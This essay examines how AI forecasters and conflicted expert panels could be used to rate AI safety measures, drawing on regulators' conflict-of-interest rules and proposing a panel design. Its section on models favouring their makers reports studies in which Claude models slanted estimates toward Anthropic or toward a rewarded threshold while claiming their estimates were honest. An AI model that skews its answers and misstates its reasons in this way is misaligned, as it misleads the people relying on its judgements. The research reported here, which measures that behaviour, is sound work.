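Language models have become very good at forecasting events. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, an online forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. In July of that year, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters on the institute's own test, though the test's most recent human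 forecasts were from 2024.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

Some of this skill applies directly to safety measures. One question in the Metaculus Cup was whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. A system that forecasts such events well could help judge whether a legislature will pass an audit law, or how many labs will adopt a safety practice. Governments have begun to buy such forecasts, and the British start-up Mantic has already worked for the UK government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI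 to predict the future*.

Whether an audit law would *work* is a different kind of question. Answering it means comparing what happens with the law to what would happen without it. Only one of those outcomes can be observed, and the contests don't score such comparisons. After the weak results on conditional forecasts, staff at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that they expect AI systems to improve gradually and that the systems are probably still behind the best human forecasters on such questions.

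The institute is now testing causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with a law. This test is closer to rating a safety measure than any contest is, but a game has fixed rules, while a company under audit may look for ways around the rules it faces.

The subject is also a problem, because AI forecasters, like human ones, have underestimated AI progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, in summer 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI has since solved one. A panel that expects slow progress may underrate measures that matter only for much more capable systems.

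Assigning roles may not fix this. When Astral Codex Ten asked about telling a model to adopt the views of people who expect rapid progress, the institute's staff said the model just raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what those views imply.

### Shared errors

Simulated experts that run on the same model mostly make the same mistakes, which averaging can't remove. In Lorenz and Fritz's version of the ransomware study, two roles on one model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, and the same role on two models differed by 4.8. After feedback, the gap between roles was 0.5 points and the gap between models was 4.4. So adding 50 more roles would make the result look more reliable without making it much more accurate.

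The obvious reply is to mix models from different companies, but these share errors as well. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, scored three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions with known answers. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. If every pair of forecasters has the same correlation *r*, averaging *n* of them is worth about as much as averaging

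*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Three models would then count as

3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2

independent forecasters, and a thousand would count as only 1.3.

The correlation of 0.77 probably exaggerates the problem. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which was either 0 or 1. Two people who rightly give a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of heads will both be wrong by half, in the same direction, though neither misjudged anything. Some of the correlation comes from chance in the outcomes. Spiro compares it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from earlier research and may not be comparable. The models tested are also well out of date.

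Models also share errors on questions with a fixed right answer, which avoid this difficulty. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The overlap was larger for more accurate models, even when different companies had built them, so the errors of better models may not be more independent.

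In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions and the best single model on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but a correct answer usually loses the vote when only one or two models give it.

Mixing models can still help if organisers choose them for their differences as well as their scores. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives an example in which a varied group with an average accuracy of 72 per cent answers correctly, while a group averaging 81 per cent fails because nearly all its members are GPT models that share a blind spot. Many of the best forecasting systems combine models from several firms. But adding more models doesn't help by itself. In Wilson's comparison, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points per question, far more than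 the team of the ten best bots did.

Models also share errors with the people whose writing they learned from. A model trained since 2023 has probably processed the GovAI survey and many articles recommending audits. If it then rates audits highly, a reader could mistake a repetition of the survey for an independent opinion. Lorenz and Fritz guarded against this in the two cybersecurity comparisons by using human studies published after the training cutoffs of GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1. That is no longer possible for popular safety measures, but an organiser could use a new, precisely described measure that nobody has rated in public.

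### Do models favour their makers?

Most of the leading models come from companies that safety measures would regulate. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years, and mentioned that the user might invest in a particular company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when that company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini was slightly biased against Google. Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely admitted that it had affected the estimate. The biases in the study were often small.

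Models also vary in how much they favor their own provider's products when writing code. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers* (2026) measured this preference relative to a control. When the models worked as agents, it was 39 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 7 for GPT-5.4. When asked directly, one Amazon model leaned against Amazon's products.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that a model's self-preference depended on the identity researchers gave it, so a model told that it was a rival's product preferred the rival. An organiser who casts a model as a lab employee might therefore introduce a bias.

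None of these tests covered safety measures, and a model could easily be biased in favour of such measures. Betley and colleagues also asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that an answer on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause. An unbiased model would land on that side half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90 per cent of the time, and Claude models often insisted that their estimates were honest while adjusting them. A model that regards audits as good for the world might similarly inflate its estimate of how well they work.

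Organisers can test for favouritism by asking about the same audit duty several times and changing only the company's name. Using models from several developers should dilute any preference for one firm over another, but it would not remove a preference that all the models might share, such as for light regulation of AI companies.

Calibration questions are a better check, and models can answer hundreds of them cheaply. The answers have to be unpublished, and the organiser has to test each new version of a model again. A model that scores well could still have a conflict of interest, as lab staff could. The test should therefore include questions such as how many serious faults auditors will find in Anthropic's next model, so that the organiser can see whether Claude's errors favour Anthropic more than GPT's or Gemini's do.

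## How could a panel be run without leaning on lab staff?

An organiser could exclude lab staff, cap their share of the panel, let them give evidence but not rate the measures, report each sector's ratings separately, or weight every panellist's ratings by tested performance.

Excluding lab staff is the easiest option to defend in public, but it would have removed 25 of the GovAI survey's 51 respondents and most of the first-hand knowledge of how labs test their models. A rule that considers only current employers would also admit an academic who recently left a lab but still owns shares in it.

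A cap keeps some of that knowledge. In the GovAI survey, lab staff gave government notification a mean rating of 0.55 and everyone else gave it 1.23. If lab staff had been one in five of the raters, the mean would have been

0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 1.23 ≈ 1.09,

compared with 0.90 in the actual survey. But there is no obvious reason to prefer a fifth to a tenth or a third, and on a small panel a cap leaves two or three people to represent a whole industry.

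Lab staff can give evidence and leave the rating to others. They can explain how an audit works inside a company and answer questions. This may limit their influence less than it seems to, because a persuasive witness can sway every rater on a panel of 25, while a single rater has only 4 per cent of the weight in the average. An organiser can at least measure how far the evidence moved the estimates by collecting them before and after it is given.

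Reporting each sector's results separately, as in the appendix to the GovAI survey, hides the least. However, averages for small groups are noisy, and somebody still has to decide which figure goes in the summary. Readers can also quote whichever sector's average suits them.

Performance weighting looks like the fairest option, but it doesn't correct a skewed panel. It rewards accurate answers to test questions whoever employs the expert, and lab staff may know more about the test topics. Suppose that two of ten panellists work at labs, that their test results earn them a score of 0.6 each, and that the other eight earn 0.1 each. The lab staff's share of the weight is then

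(2 × 0.6) ÷ (2 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.1) = 60 per cent,

up from 20 per cent with equal weights. An analyst could prevent this by fixing each sector's total weight and using test scores only to divide it among that sector's members.

### What established bodies require

Food regulators have long needed advice from people with inside knowledge of an industry. The *Decision of the Executive Director of the European Food Safety Authority* (2025) bars anyone who currently works for an affected company or invests in one from the scientific panels that advise the EU on food risks. Other ties to the subject under review, such as past consultancy for a company, disqualify an expert for two years after they end. So does private research money if it exceeds 25 per cent of the expert's relevant funding.

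EFSA can still invite a conflicted person as a "hearing expert", who may present a topic and answer questions but may not vote, draft or join the panel's discussion. It sometimes grants a waiver to let an essential and irreplaceable expert join a working group, but never to a current industry employee. If applied to AI, these rules would bar all current lab staff from rating and make most former staff wait two years, by which time much of what they knew would be out of date.

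The American rules are slightly looser. The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence for Committees* (2021) excludes anyone with a financial interest that a committee's work could directly and predictably affect, including anyone employed by an affected company. It exempts diversified funds and assets worth less than $15,000, so an academic whose pension fund holds some Microsoft shares could serve. If nobody else available has the necessary expertise, the Academies can appoint an expert with a conflict, but they have to announce the conflict on their website and in the report.

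The two bodies differ more over academics and campaigners. EFSA generally doesn't count teaching or research at a public institution as a conflict, but it doesn't let experts review or rate their own work. An interpretability researcher at a public university could therefore rate audits but not her own method. The National Academies also require members to disclose their own public statements, and any ties from the past five years to organisations that have taken a public position on a central issue. Someone who had worked for a non-profit that campaigned for a pause could serve, but readers would know about it. Members may hold strong views if they remain open to changing them, and the Academies may appoint others with contrasting views to balance them.

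Such rules have often followed scandals. EFSA reformed its policy in 2017 after allegations about conflicts of interest and requests from the European Parliament and civil society. That June, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Recruitment errors* (2017) had put the share of EFSA's panel experts with financial conflicts at 46 per cent, though this was a campaign group's own assessment. According to Taylor's *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*, the US National Academies began printing conflicts in their reports after it emerged that some committee members had not disclosed industry ties. The watchdog POGO (2021) thinks the Academies' current policy still lets through people with potentially problematic interests.

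A declaration is also of little use if nobody checks it. EFSA checks a random sample of declarations twice a year, and can ask to see the experts' tax returns as part of the check. It can ban someone for up to ten years for hiding a conflict of interest.

These rules are for committees that write and adopt advice. For panels that only estimate a quantity, EFSA's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) is more open to industry experts. In its invented example, four experts estimate how much bacteria will grow in imported food on its way to the buyer, and two of them work for food or transport companies. The organisers list the kinds of knowledge they need, then look for people who have each kind. They ask every candidate to suggest others, including "counter-experts" known to hold opposing views. EFSA also strongly recommends having a neutral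 outsider run the exercise if the question is contentious.

A panel on AI safety measures falls somewhere between the two. Its members only supply estimates, but they are in effect judging rules that some of their employers would have to follow.

### Protocols and records

Soares and colleagues compare five protocols, which differ mainly in how much the experts interact and how the analyst combines their answers. One is SHELF, the Sheffield elicitation framework, in which the experts finish by negotiating a group answer. Another is the reference protocol of Britain's Medical Research Council (MRC), which keeps the experts apart.

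| Protocol | Contact between experts | Group answer |
|---|---|---|
| SHELF | Open discussion after private estimates | Consensus |
| EFSA's version of Delphi | Anonymous answers and reasons only | Average after a fixed number of rounds |
| Classical model | None required | Average weighted by test scores |
| IDEA | Discussion between two private estimates | Average, with or without test weights |
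| MRC reference protocol | None | Average with equal weights |

The choice of protocol affects whether anyone can later remove the lab staff's influence. SHELF produces a single consensus answer, so an analyst who wanted to exclude the lab staff would have to go back to the private estimates. The MRC protocol makes it easy to exclude them, but outsiders never hear what lab staff know. With IDEA and Delphi, outsiders can hear from lab staff and an analyst can still exclude the staff later, if the organisers keep the first-round answers.

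Soares and colleagues don't recommend a single protocol, but they urge people to report the method they used. They cite a review of 25 company submissions to NICE, the British body that assesses new treatments. Of these, 23 used some form of expert elicitation, but only four gave specific details of the method. EFSA expects a full record, including how the organisers chose the experts, the training material, the questions, the analysis, each expert's anonymised reasons, and any complaints from participants.

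### What the AI studies disclosed

By these standards, the MIT-led Delphi study of AI risks and the GovAI survey both disclosed little about conflicts. Saeri and colleagues state that the five members of their core team had no competing interests. They say only that some of the panellists who became co-authors "may hold positions" in organisations with a commercial or policy interest in AI. They argue that anonymous answers and aggregate reporting limit the effect of such interests. Aggregation dilutes one person's bias, but not a bias that many panellists share. Most of the 272 experts are named as authors or in the acknowledgements, so a determined reader could look up their employers, though not their shareholdings.

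The researchers disclose that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design but had no influence on the data or the analysis. They traced 163 participants to their 826 direct invitations and referrals. The other 109 or so apparently came through a public self-nomination form and professional networks, so nobody can tell how many people saw the call and didn't respond.

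Schuett and colleagues named only the 33 respondents who agreed to this. They asked respondents which sector they worked in, but the published questions don't cover shares, grants or past jobs. They collected names on a separate form from the answers. This protected respondents well, but it also means nobody can check whether the people with the most at stake answered differently.

### A design for ten measures

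A panel could use lab staff's knowledge and still let readers see the results with lab staff's answers left out. It would have five groups of seven people: AGI lab staff, academics, people from civil society, government officials, and safety engineers from aviation or nuclear power. No company would supply more than two people, because 11 of the 12 named lab respondents to the GovAI survey came from Google DeepMind.

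Seven people per group allows for dropouts. According to Hanea and colleagues, averages from fewer than five people are sensitive to outliers, and having more than 12 adds little. If the panel shrinks as much as Saeri and colleagues' did, 28 of the 35 will finish, or between five and six per group on average. At the 12 per cent response rate that Uuk and colleagues had from industry, filling the lab group alone would take about 58 invitations.

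The selectors shouldn't pick people simply because they are famous, since Hanea and colleagues report that neither credentials nor peers' recommendations predict good judgement. Some of the engineers from nuclear power may have done similar work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has tried its elicitation guidance in a small exercise, and *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018) describes a structured process for experts who assess earthquake hazards.

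Before joining, everyone completes a form that covers the past five years and includes close family:

- shares, options or promised shares in any AI developer, ignoring diversified funds
- jobs and consulting work for AI developers, auditors or campaign groups
- grants, with the funder's name and any conditions
- public statements for or against any of the ten measures
- products, research or services that a measure would create demand for

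The European Commission tells people filling in its disclosure form that a declared interest isn't necessarily a conflict. The same applies here, so an auditor may rate audits, although EFSA's rule on rating one's own work might forbid it. The analyst marks the auditor's rating and checks whether the result changes without it.

Each measure needs wording exact enough that two raters would interpret it the same way. In the table, "developer" means one of the five companies with the most capable models.

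| Measure | Wording |
|---|---|
| Audit | Outsiders with no financial tie to the developer test each new model for four weeks, with full access, before its release. |
| Risk assessment | Before each release, a senior officer outside the product team signs a written assessment and can block the release. |
| Capability tests | The developer tests each model for help with weapons and cyberattacks before release and every three months afterwards. |
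| Near-miss reports | The developer reports near misses, as well as incidents, to a national authority within 72 hours. |
| Pause rule | The developer stops training within a day if a model crosses a danger threshold published in advance. |
| Government notice | The developer tells a national authority 30 days before releasing any model more capable than its last. |
| Misuse monitoring | Software screens all use of the model, and staff review every serious alert within a day. |
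| Customer checks | The developer verifies the identity of every business customer before giving it access. |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff may take safety concerns to a regulator without losing their jobs or shares. |
| Secure model files | Outside specialists try to steal the model's files once a year, and the developer fixes what they find within 90 days. |

Raters answer two questions about each measure:

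1. Suppose that, under the laws in force on 1 January 2027, the developers' models would contribute to 100 serious incidents over the next five years, each killing at least ten people or costing at least $100 million. How many of the 100 would this measure prevent if every developer carried it out as worded?
2. If a law required the measure, how likely is it that the developers would be carrying it out as worded two years later?

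Experts answer the first question in the four-part IDEA form and the second with a probability and a plausible range. The analyst multiplies each expert's two best guesses. For example, if an expert thinks audits would prevent 30 of the 100 incidents and have a 50 per cent chance of proper execution, their expected benefit is 15 incidents prevented. This counts half-hearted compliance as no benefit, which is too harsh but treats every measure alike.

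The organisers first try the questions on two or three people who won't be on the panel. Panellists communicate in writing, under pseudonyms. Everyone reads the same file of evidence, with contributions from labs, auditors and critics, and makes private estimates. They then discuss their reasons in five teams of seven, each with at least one member from every group, and estimate again.

Ten measures with two questions each make 20 questions, which is as many as Hanea and colleagues consider reasonable for one day. The repliCATS groups needed about half an hour per question, or ten hours for 20. EFSA suggests one to two hours for training in probability, so with the form each expert would spend about 12 hours, probably spread over several weeks. If all 35 stayed to the end and charged $300 an hour, their fees would be

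35 × 12 × $300 = $126,000.

Paying two organisers an assumed $12,000 a month each for four months would add $96,000. The total would then be about $220,000, roughly 2 per cent of the hypothetical $10 million for one research area in the IAPS survey. The total could be much lower if panellists worked unpaid.

This design weights the experts within each group equally and gives each group a fifth of the total weight, even if some of its members drop out. Weighting experts by performance would add at least 30 questions to the original 20, even if it covered only engineering, law and security, because EFSA recommends at least ten calibration questions per discipline.

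### Leaving out one group at a time

The analyst then recalculates the ranking five times, leaving out a different group each time. The table shows invented results for the four leading measures, as the expected number of incidents prevented out of 100. The other six measures score lower in every column.

| | Full panel | Without labs | Without academia | Without civil society | Without government | Without engineers |
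|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | 16 | 16.5 | 16 | 15.5 | 16 | 16 |
| Misuse monitoring | 13 | 11 | 13.5 | 14 | 13 | 13.5 |
| Pause rule | 12 | 14 | 11.5 | 10.5 | 12.5 | 11.5 |
| Near-miss reports | 11 | 11.5 | 11 | 11.5 | 11 | 10 |

Audits rank first whichever group is left out. Misuse monitoring ranks second in the full panel but fourth without the labs, because in this example lab staff gave it an average of 21 and the other groups gave it an average of 11. The pause rule moves in the opposite direction and drops to fourth without civil society.

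A simple rule is to call a measure's place in the top three robust if it passes two tests. It has to stay in the top three whichever group the analyst leaves out. It also has to be there in at least 900 of 1,000 redrawn panels, which a computer makes by picking members of each group at random, with repeats allowed. Only audits pass the first test here. The second guards against a ranking that depends on one or two people. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of about 10 incidents, the average of 28 people has a standard error of about

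10 ÷ √28 ≈ 1.9,

so a one-point lead for misuse monitoring over the pause rule means very little. The organisers should publish the rule before they collect any answers, or they will be tempted to choose one that their favourite measure passes.

Group labels miss some lab ties. A professor with a lab grant and a civil servant who still owns lab shares both stay in the panel "without labs". The analyst should therefore make a sixth calculation that leaves out everyone whose form shows a financial tie to a lab.

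Removing lab staff's second-round answers doesn't remove their influence on the other panelists. If lab staff persuaded the engineers during the discussion that audits are useless, the engineers' final estimates will reflect that. The analyst should therefore run the same calculations on the first-round answers, which everyone gave before the discussion. If a measure reaches the top three only in the second round, a good argument may have moved it there, and the written reasons should include that argument.

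### Anonymity, access and the size of the pool

Lab staff will speak more freely if their employers can't identify their answers, but readers need to know who was on the panel and what they stood to gain. The organisers can publish each panellist's name and declared interests without linking either to individual answers. A trusted outside body would keep the record of who gave which answer.

That body should also rerun the analysis before publication. In the GovAI survey, nobody outside the team could check an impossible test statistic because the sector data were private. Some risk of exposure remains, because if four members of a five-person group share their answers, they can work out the fifth person's answer from the published average.

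Even a secret ballot wouldn't stop a lab from choosing which of its employees take part. EFSA's model invitation asks experts to confirm that they have any permission they need, and many lab employees would need it from their employer, who could approve only the loyal ones. Inviting people directly, and accepting only those whose contracts let them take part in a private capacity, would reduce this risk but also shrink the pool of experts.

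A shared file of evidence only partly makes up for outsiders' lack of access, because the labs decide what to put in it. The organisers could ask all five developers the same factual questions, such as how many releases a safety test delayed last year and for how long, and list the companies that refused to answer. People who recently left the labs can also say whether the answers sound right, as far as their confidentiality agreements allow.

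Few specialists have no lab ties. Schuett and colleagues thought the 92 people they invited included a large share of the field's leading experts. A strict rule against lab ties would exclude lab staff and many others, including academics with lab grants and former employees with shares. The remaining specialists may depend on a handful of philanthropic funders, who have their own views about AI risk.

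Safety engineers are the easiest experts to add to the pool. They may know from experience how audits fail and why people don't report near misses, but they could be misled by the comparison with aircraft or reactors, whose designs change far more slowly than AI models do. They would also know less about misuse monitoring than about audits. The organisers should therefore publish how many people in each group felt able to judge each measure, since a rating from five engineers who were mostly guessing shouldn't count as independent support.
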